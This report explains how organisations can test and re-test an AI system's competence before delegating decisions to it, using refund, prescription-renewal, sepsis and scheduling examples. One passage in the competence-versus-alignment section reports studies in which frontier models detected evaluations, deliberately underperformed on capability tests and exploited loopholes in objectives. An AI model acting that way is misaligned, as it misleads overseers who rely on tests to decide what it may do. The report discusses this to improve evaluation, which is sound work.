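# Assessing and Re-assessing Whether an AI System Is Competent for a Delegated Decision

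## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one first. A retailer delegates refund decisions when a model grants refunds that no one reviews beforehand. A computing centre also delegates a decision when its software agent restarts a service, one of the everyday examples in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). An organisation that delegates such decisions needs evidence that the system makes them well enough. That evidence becomes outdated because developers update models and new cases stop resembling the ones in the test.

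The refund case illustrates four terms that recur in this report. Suppose the retailer writes down that the model may decide claims of up to £50 on orders less than thirty days old, using the customer's message and the order record, but must refer to staff any claim that mentions an injury. The task scope is this set of written limits on the cases, inputs, actions and conditions that the delegation covers. The comparator is whoever or whatever would decide if the model did not, here the customer-service team. The pass mark is the level of performance the model must reach, which the retailer sets before testing. It might be no more than two wrong refusals in every hundred valid claims. Competence is performance within the task scope that meets the pass mark under the conditions of actual use.

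The words about actual use mean that a model is not competent at the task if it reaches the mark on tidy sample claims but misses it on real ones, which contain misspellings and half-remembered order numbers. Fixing the mark in advance matters because an organisation that has already seen the results and paid for the system can nearly always find some mark that the system reached. The comparator is needed to interpret the result, since a failure rate of 3% looks bad compared with a team that gets 1% of cases wrong but good compared with one that gets 8% wrong.

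An assessment of competence applies to the whole system, not to the model alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on AI agents, represents the system under assessment as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the "harness", the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates. Part of the paper's case rests on SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers found that the commands and feedback they gave a model materially changed its performance. A retailer that rewrites the model's instructions therefore has a different system from the one that was tested.

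### Where advice ends

Zhu and Cai describe a range of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under a person's approval, to direct action. In this report, only direct action counts as a delegated decision. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out in practice. The two can easily differ. For example, a system that only recommends has no formal authority, but it is effectively making the decisions if the person who signs off approves every recommendation.

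Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A summary for employers on the legal directory Chambers says that, in practice, a person must have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London technology office LOTI produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, asks that the review be timely, meaningful and competent.

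In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. Banks granted or refused the loans, but the court treated the score itself as a decision because a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The economists Aghion and Tirole had drawn a similar distinction in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that select which options a manager sees and frame the trade-offs between them. Such a system can acquire real authority even though the manager still gives final approval.

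When reviewers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Telling which is true requires knowing whether they had the time and information to spot a bad recommendation, and whether they would have rejected it.

An organisation that moves from advice to delegation will be tempted to reuse the figures it gathered while people were still approving the system's decisions. Those figures may mix the system's raw performance (how good its decisions are before anyone corrects them) with the effect of the corrections. Once people stop approving the decisions, they take effect as the system made them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how to ration supervision, ends by recommending that quality be measured both before and after correction and that the two measurements be kept separate.

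### Authority as well as work

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for handing tasks between people and AI agents. It treats delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, defining it as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and establishes trust between the parties. A retailer that delegates refund decisions to a model, for instance, gives it the authority to turn down claims on the retailer's behalf. The paper sets aside simple outsourcing that a software subroutine could handle. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages does work that clerks used to do, but it has no discretion.

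Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, a running example from here on, puts the same transfer in legal form. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) permits Doctronic's AI system to "authorize" renewals of prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, and commits the state's licensing division not to take enforcement action over it. A physician must still approve every renewal the system proposes, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October.

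Being able to make a decision well does not give an AI system the authority to make it. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well and have no power to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. A person or institution has to grant that authority and needs a reason for doing so.

Accountability is harder to delegate than authority, even if a definition of delegation includes both. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* compares an AI agent with a scientist who runs a simulation. The scientist knows that their conduct can affect their career, which makes the delegation more stable before anything goes wrong. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the investigation and repairs happen outside the system, and accountability shifts away from the process that chose the action. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility can also spread across a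 chain of agents until no one can tell who is to blame, and they call for strict roles and bounded scopes to prevent this.

This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect. If it is right, weak evidence of competence is a bigger problem when delegating to an AI system than to an employee. A manager who delegates to an employee relies partly on what the employee has shown and partly on what the employee stands to lose. With an AI system, the manager has only the first kind of assurance and so has to rely more on tests and monitoring.

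### How much evidence a task calls for

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, such as its duration and cost. They use the list mainly to match tasks to agents and set the level of oversight, but four of the characteristics also affect how much an organisation should know before it lets a system decide.

Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. The more critical the task, the stricter the pass mark should be. If the refund model decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly grants one in a hundred, the retailer loses at most £5,000 a month. At the same error rate, 10,000 prescription renewals a month would leave a hundred patients with a wrong decision about their medicine.

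Uncertainty here means ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the chance of success. As it increases, tests must cover a wider range of cases, because the organisation can infer little about unfamiliar cases from good results on familiar ones.

Verifiability is how easily and cheaply an outcome can be checked. Formal proofs are highly verifiable because a program can check them. Open-ended research is at the other extreme, and Tomašev and colleagues say it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. When verifiability is low, an assessor has to spend more on each test case and is less certain of the marking.

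Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a decision's effects. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, while sending the email or deleting the database is not. An organisation must establish that the system is competent before delegating decisions whose effects it cannot undo. If it can undo mistakes, it may start after a modest test and learn from the first few hundred live decisions, provided it checks them.

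Critical, irreversible tasks that are also hard to check are difficult to delegate, because they require the most evidence but provide the least. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps breaking it into smaller parts until each part can be verified this way. This works when doing each part well is enough to do the whole task well. But a diagnosis or a legal strategy can fail even if every step in it checks out, and for such tasks the rule may mean that the organisation should not delegate yet. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that rigorous monitoring of a high-consequence task may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. They allow short, low-stakes and predictable tasks to skip these procedures.

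### Competence, alignment and legitimacy

Delegating a decision to an AI system raises three questions: whether the system can do the task (competence), whether it will do the task as its principal intended (alignment), and whether anyone should hand it the decision at all (legitimacy). People often conflate these questions, usually by offering an accuracy figure as an answer to all three. This report covers competence, but alignment and legitimacy limit what a competence result can justify.

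Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the example of expert agencies to separate competence from alignment. Legislatures create these agencies because the agencies know more than the legislators do. An agency may then drift from its public purpose, for instance because the industry it regulates has captured it. A captured agency can still be as skilled as before, so testing its staff's skill would not reveal the problem.

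An AI system can score well on an imperfectly specified objective by exploiting a loophole, which Tomašev and colleagues treat as a core alignment problem. They also cite controlled experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on capability tests, while behaving differently elsewhere. They think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But a competence test supports a conclusion about live decisions only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. Testing on a random sample of real cases addresses ordinary error, but it doesn't solve this problem if the system can tell the sample from live decisions.

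A second limit is that a pass mark can leave out qualities that matter. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on work by Holmström and Milgrom to argue that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and therefore hard to write into a contract. They are just as hard to write into a pass mark. A refund model can meet its target for wrong refusals and still be curt with confused customers if no one thought to measure how it treats them.

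No level of performance is enough to make a delegated decision legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses the position that accuracy, efficiency and fairness are necessary for a legitimate automated decision but not sufficient. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly but leaves the people affected with no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applies, a problem that its error rate would not reveal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised this type of objection to the Doctronic pilot when it wrote that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and better renewal figures would not resolve that complaint.

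People disagree about what legitimacy requires, but it surely requires more of a public authority than of a shop. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) holds that those who exercise high-stakes governing power must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen, though they need not explain the model's inner workings. Publishing the task's scope and pass mark would partly meet this requirement. Caputo takes from American administrative law the idea that a delegation should have a limited purpose and an "intelligible principle" to guide it. He suggests that some matters, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, might need to stay under human design or close human instruction.

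A serious reply is that refusing to delegate also harms people. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and a judge's standing is little comfort to someone wrongly detained because the judge was tired. This is a good reason to measure the alternative as carefully as the system, but a defendant would still not know who chose the rule or how to contest it. A clear failure on competence can therefore be enough to rule out a delegation, while a clear pass removes only one of the objections to it.

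### The assessment cycle and the dependence problem

Assessment runs in a cycle. The organisation defines the task scope, the comparator and the pass mark, and tests the system against them. If the system passes, someone with the power to do so authorises it to decide some or all of the cases. The organisation then monitors the decisions and reviews the delegation at a set interval, or sooner if something important changes. After each review, it extends the scope, narrows it, leaves it unchanged or withdraws the delegation. Tomašev and colleagues treat assessment as continuous, with monitoring that may be constant, periodic or triggered by events. Zhu and Cai propose a rule for extending the scope, called "justified delegation", under which an organisation widens what a system may do only where the evidence supports bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery, among other things.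 They offer the rule as a heuristic, not a certifiable score.

The cycle assumes that whoever judges the system can do so independently, which is often doubtful. The grader may be another AI model that makes the same mistakes as the system it grades. Human reviewers may rely on the system's suggestions until they can no longer do the task unaided. The organisation in charge may depend on the developer for information. Utah does so in part, since Doctronic reports its own agreement rates to the state and uses a language model to review patient interactions. Caputo supposes that everyone working in AI governance likely already relies on chatbots, at least for research assistance and editing. An assessment can still be useful under these conditions, but agreement between the system and its judge is weaker evidence of competence because both may be wrong about the same case.

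## What general test scores reveal about a particular task

Until an organisation tests a system on its own cases, its main evidence is usually the developer's benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems or software bugs to repair. No benchmark consists of one retailer's refund claims, so the retailer has to judge how well a score on other work predicts the system's performance on those claims.

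### Why one score predicts many others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly as benchmarks in the same category, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively. Epoch's notes on its method swap these two figures, presumably by mistake.

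Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, and the weakest is 0.46. Some of that agreement is automatic because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

Principal component analysis gives another view of the same pattern by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation among models as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one such sum, with only positive weights, explains about half of that variation. Most of the rest is consistent with noise, except for a weaker pattern on which models score high if they are good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

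These correlations probably overstate what a buyer can learn. Epoch's data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. A retailer is choosing among two or three current models that are much closer in ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that current models differ on some highly correlated benchmarks, including the advanced mathematics set FrontierMath. The number of factors an analysis finds also depends on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis of language models that found three factors with another that found one.

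Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may govern how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so that improving it raises performance on all of them. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for delegation because, if developers raise each ability separately, a high index value predicts performance on the kinds of work they trained for, which are unlikely to include applying one retailer's returns policy.

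### Tasks that look alike to people

The best-known evidence of uneven performance comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants did 18 subtasks on developing a product and bringing it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the paper, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Others had to solve a business case by combining information from a spreadsheet and interviews. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% for the two groups with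 GPT-4.

The result is striking because both assignments look like ordinary consulting. But the firm chose the business case because GPT-4 would give a wrong but convincing answer, and *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a co-author's account on One Useful Thing, reports that such a task was hard to find. The experiment therefore shows that sharp drops in performance existed in 2023, but not how common they were. It also measured people working with GPT-4, some of whom evidently overruled it. A delegated decision would depend on GPT-4's performance alone, which the experiment did not measure.

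People are poor at guessing where these drops occur. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks, trained a small language model to predict when people change their minds, and compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 matched expectations best (0.569) if users deploy a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, but worst (0.379) if they require 99% confidence.

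That last place is weak evidence, because the best model at the 99% threshold scored 0.392, so all the models are within 0.013 of each other, on a sample of 500 question pairs. The beliefs are also a model's estimate of what people would think. A hypothetical example in the same paper is more persuasive. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may give it all their mathematics, and it will then make more mistakes than the first model, which is only given arithmetic. An organisation that writes its task scope after an impressive demonstration runs the same risk.

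Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In a more recent *Nature* paper, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that one small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on a benchmark of basic mathematics problems, 61.8% on the easy half of an olympiad set and 13.3% on the hard half. The benchmarks' creators all describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post about the same research, adds that newer models generally beat older ones, but not on every ability. The 15 models profiled in the paper all predate 2026, so the latest systems may have closed some of these gaps.

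A benchmark's name can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues rated what each item in 20 benchmarks requires and found that every benchmark either failed to measure what its designers claimed or also measured much else. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its items differ mainly in how much attention it takes to pick the relevant details out of a patient's notes. A clinic that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score would therefore learn mainly how well the model finds those details.

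### One sepsis model in four health systems

A general claim can also fail when the same task is done in a different place. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies records software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model alerts clinicians and leaves the decision to them, but a hospital needs the same kind of evidence to rely on its advice as it would to delegate the decision.

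Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external checks of the first version of Epic's model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

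In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that one reason Epic's internal results did not carry over may be that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient on antibiotics often has a doctor who already suspects an infection, so a model can look accurate by relying on the doctor's suspicion.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it beforehand.

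| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's AUROC claim held up well, but it would have been a poor guide to running the model. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, because it needs a threshold as low as 14 to catch even 60%. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a flagged patient at MetroHealth was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there.

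The figures also omit patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, whom Wong and colleagues excluded on Epic's recommendation. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that plans to use the model for such patients cannot tell from these results how well it would work for them. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally, which seems right even though the developer's claim turned out to be roughly true. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

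### Predicting success case by case

An average score also assigns every case the same chance of success, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting which cases a model will get right. A retailer that knows a model gets 80% of claims right still doesn't know which claims it will get wrong, and it needs to know that to decide which ones to escalate.

An assessor model estimates an AI system's chance of success on a particular item before the system attempts it. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed described the approach in 2022. To build an assessor, an evaluator runs the system on thousands of items and records which answers are right. The evaluator then converts each item into numbers and trains a second model to predict success from them. These numbers could be an embedding, which is a list of coordinates that represents the meaning of a text. An organisation could send the cases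 with low estimates to a person.

Demand profiles replace the embedding with numbers that people can interpret. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what an item requires, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of applied sciences. GPT-4o rates the item from 0 to 5 or above on each scale. Five people also rated a sample of items and reached conclusions close to GPT-4o's. A refund claim with a forty-message email thread might rate 4 for attention and 1 for quantitative reasoning.

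The scales that rate a task's demands can also measure a system's abilities. Zhou and colleagues ran each model on 16,108 rated items from 63 tasks. For each scale, they plotted the model's success rate against the demand level, using only items on which no other demand was higher, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the items at that level right and most of the items at level 2. These scales help explain the DeepSeek model's uneven mathematics scores. Its reasoning abilities lie between 4.2 and 4.5, far above what the basic problems demand and about equal to what the hard olympiad problems demand.

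Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor to predict individual results from the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used embeddings and with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from an item's text. They also withheld whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, from the training data to test the assessors on unfamiliar material. The table gives average AUROCs across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

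| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on how similar two texts look can fail on new benchmarks. The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the embedding assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell to 0.40 on such benchmarks, so it tended to assign higher chances of success to the items that GPT-4o got wrong. The AUROC of the assessor that uses demand ratings fell much less, to 0.75. This means that, given one item the system will get right and one it will get wrong, the assessor gives the first the better chance three times out of four.

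According to Microsoft's post, the method predicts performance with "approximately 88% accuracy", even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure looks like the paper's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.83.

The method also worked less well for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, for which its score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, which left the assessor with few failures to learn from. The shortage would presumably be worse with today's stronger models until someone adds harder items. The scales also cover only text, not navigation, images or robotics. A refund agent that looks up orders and issues payments can fail in ways that written questions do not test.

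For a delegated decision, the size of the forecast's error matters most. On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by about four percentage points on average. That is good for a forecast about unfamiliar work, but too imprecise to show that the model meets the retailer's pass mark, which allows only two wrong refusals in every hundred valid claims.

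### The general score as a prior

General evidence still deserves some weight, and Bayesian statistics offers a simple way to include it. The organisation treats its starting expectation, called a prior, as if it came from a certain number of imaginary test cases, then adds the real ones.

Suppose benchmark scores lead the retailer to expect that a model will decide 90% of claims correctly, and the retailer values that expectation at 20 cases. It counts as 18 right and 2 wrong. The retailer then tests the model on 50 of its own claims, and the model gets 30 right. The combined estimate is

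(18 + 30) / (20 + 50) = 48 / 70 ≈ 69%

The retailer's own test gives 60% and the benchmarks suggest 90%. The combined estimate is closer to the test result because the test has 50 real cases, while the benchmark estimate is given the weight of 20 imaginary ones. In general, if the prior estimate is *p* with the weight of *m* cases, and the system then answers *k* out of *n* test cases correctly, the new estimate is (*mp* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

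The estimate depends heavily on the choice of 20. If the retailer had given the prior the weight of 200 cases, the estimate would be 84%, and at 5 cases it would be about 63%. The best guide to choosing the weight is the retailer's own record of how far earlier models' results on its cases differed from what their general scores suggested. Giving a 90% prior the weight of 20 cases means expecting a typical gap of six or seven percentage points. The sepsis and olympiad results suggest that gaps are often larger, so an organisation with no record of its own should probably choose a smaller number.

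In this example, the prior looks wrong. It allowed only about a 1% chance that the model's true success rate was below 70%, but the model scored 60% on the test. The retailer would do better to find out what its claims contain that the benchmarks lack, and to rely on the 60% in the meantime.

A general score is more useful earlier, when the retailer is choosing which models to test. Zhou and colleagues accept that average accuracy carries over to some extent when someone is picking a system. But the general score should not count towards the pass mark. If the pass mark were 65%, this model would fail on the retailer's own claims but pass if its benchmark scores were averaged in.

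## Defining the task and building a test for it

An organisation has to build a test from its own cases to find out how a system performs on them. It must write down the task's scope, fix the system version, choose a comparator, decide how much weight to give each type of error, sample the cases, obtain reference answers and set the pass mark. Most of this happens before anyone runs the system, and it determines what the result will mean.

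### Writing the task scope

A good task scope lets an outsider tell whether a given case falls inside it. Medicine and the self-driving car industry each have an established way of writing one.

A medical device has an "intended use". IDx-DR, for example, is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. American regulators authorised it to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). This use does not cover other eye diseases, so it was not an error when the system raised no alert for six people in the trial with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. But a patient could easily take a clear result to mean healthy eyes.

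BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines a self-driving car's "operational design domain" as the conditions its makers designed the driving system for. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only in a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. These conditions can change during a journey, so the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the domain.

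An office decision needs limits on both the cases the model handles and the conditions it works under. The refund model's scope already defines which claims qualify, but it should also specify what happens when the order database is offline or a product recall triples the number of claims. The test should include some cases just outside the scope, to check whether the model refers them to staff.

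The task definition should be just as precise about which actions the system may take. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gave 3,780 insurance claims to six language models. The models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but they got both that decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. An insurer that lets a model set the amount should judge it by the lower figures.

### Fixing the system under test

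Because an assessment covers the whole system, a test result applies to one combination of model version, instructions, tools, memory and escalation rule. Even a small change to that combination can greatly affect the result.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that decides which caregivers a home-care agency should contact about an open shift. An early version approved 2 of 49 candidates because it treated mild preferences in their profiles as vetoes. After a one-line change to its instructions, it approved 40 of the same 49.

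Tools can matter as much. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut GPT-based agents' error rate on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8%. In *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic, Llama-3 improved by up to 92% in relative terms when it could keep notes from one case to the next. An agent that keeps notes is a slightly different system after 500 cases, so the tester has to decide what its memory should contain when the test begins.

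An escalation rule changes which cases count toward a system's accuracy, so a hospital needs to see both the accuracy on the cases the system keeps and the share of cases it keeps. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an agent with 90% accuracy on a seven-disease task. When the agent kept only the cases on which its repeated diagnoses were highly consistent, its accuracy was 98.9%, but it kept just 49.4% of cases.

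Only a test of the complete task should count towards the pass mark. Guillaume Avrin of France's national metrology laboratory, which has evaluated AI systems since 2008, distinguishes such tests from component tests and notes in *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities* that good components do not guarantee a good system. Component tests help engineers find out what to repair.

Even a fixed system can give different answers to the same case. When Wang reran 150 of the scheduling agent's recorded prompts, the agent repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. Running each case once still gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it takes repeated runs of some cases to show that two people with identical requests may get different answers.

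### Choosing the comparator

An evaluator might compare the system with the average professional, the person who would otherwise make the decision, or no service at all, and that choice can change whether the system is judged competent.

Eye screening is a good example. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a reference standard identified. They also report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Suppose a new system finds 65 of every 100 cases, while an ophthalmologist finds 73 when every patient is examined. If only half of the patients see the ophthalmologist, and they are as likely to have the disease as the rest, the ophthalmologist finds about 37 of the 100. The system then finds more cases, provided that every patient gets screened at a routine visit.

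The best default baseline is whoever would otherwise make the decision, with their real workload and attendance, because that is what the delegation replaces. Comparing the system with no service is fair only where nobody would otherwise do the work. It is also a low bar, because almost any system that catches something looks better than nothing unless the test also counts false alarms and the people the system wrongly reassures.

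When people already work with the system, the system working alone is another candidate to test. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) draws on clinical studies in which the model alone outperformed clinicians who had its help, by margins far larger than the statistical error. A hospital could not have discovered this by comparing only assisted and unassisted clinicians.

The organisation should test whichever comparator it chooses on the same cases as the AI system and mark the answers in the same way, because a published figure may come from easier cases or a stricter marker.

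### Pricing the errors

Accuracy counts every error equally, but errors are rarely equally bad. For example, an AI system that decides prescription renewals might wrongly refuse one, which sends the patient to a doctor unnecessarily, or wrongly approve one, which may leave the patient on a medicine that is harming them. The organisation using the system might give the first error a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1,000.

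| Per 100 decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrongful approvals | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Cost of wrongful refusals | 29 | 5 |
| Cost of wrongful approvals | 100 | 500 |
| Total cost | 129 | 505 |

System B is more accurate, but its errors cost almost four times as much.

The weights given to the two kinds of error are made up, but the organisation seldom needs exact ones. System A makes 2.4 more wrongful refusals than System B and 0.4 fewer wrongful approvals, so it is better whenever a wrongful approval is more than six times as bad as a wrongful refusal (2.4 / 0.4 = 6). Doctors can agree that the multiple is above six even if they disagree about whether it is 50 or 500.

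The scheduling agent is a real case of the same problem. Wang trained a smaller model on the agent's past decisions and had a professional scheduler judge both. The smaller model was slightly more accurate, at 88.8% against 86.6%. But it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the original agent, and rejected 2.4% of those the scheduler would have approved, compared with 9.8%. These figures imply that the scheduler rejected about 35% of candidates. The smaller model is the worse choice if a wrongful approval does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The harm from a wrongful approval depends on what happens after an unsuitable caregiver accepts the shift.

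Escalation has a price too, because someone has to handle the case. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simple rule for when it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the system's chance of being right, and let *R* be the cost of an error divided by the cost of a human review. If the system decides for itself, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. That equals the cost of a review when

*p* = 1 − 1/*R*

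The system should escalate below that value. If a doctor's review of a renewal costs 5, then *R* is 200 for approvals and 2 for refusals, so the system should approve only when it is at least 99.5% likely to be right, but it may refuse when it is at least 50% likely to be right. The rule holds only if the reviewer gets the case right and the system accurately estimates its chance of being right, and the organisation would have to check both.

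### Drawing the cases

Test cases should come from the work itself, ideally as a random sample of recent cases within the scope. Many tests don't meet this standard. The review *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* found that evaluations often use idealised, synthetic data instead of real patient records, which have gaps and imbalances. *InsClaimBench* drew on real claim materials and expert rules, but a language model wrote the case files, and that model was also one of the six tested.

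A test should also present information the way the live system will receive it. Medical exam questions give all the facts at once. *AgentClinic* found that accuracy on such questions could drop to less than a tenth of its original level when agents had to gather the facts step by step. If a live system will have to ask for a missing order number, the test should require it to ask too.

Random sampling finds few rare cases. If one renewal in a thousand involves a dangerous drug interaction, a random sample of 500 renewals has about a 61% chance of containing none. The solution is to sample severe cases more heavily and give each one less weight in the overall result. Each case's weight is the number of cases in its group divided by the number sampled from that group.

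Wang used this method for a different purpose, to learn more from the cases on which the two scheduling models disagreed.

| Group | Cases | Judged by the scheduler | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 77 | 77 | 1.0 |
| Both rejected | 235 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Both approved | 568 | 66 | 8.6 |

Disagreements made up 40% of the cases the scheduler judged but only 9% of all cases. Without the weights, the accuracy figures would have reflected a workload with a much higher share of disagreements than the agency's.

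Some disasters are so rare that the records contain no example. An organisation can write artificial cases for these, but it should report the results separately, since it has no frequency to weight them by.

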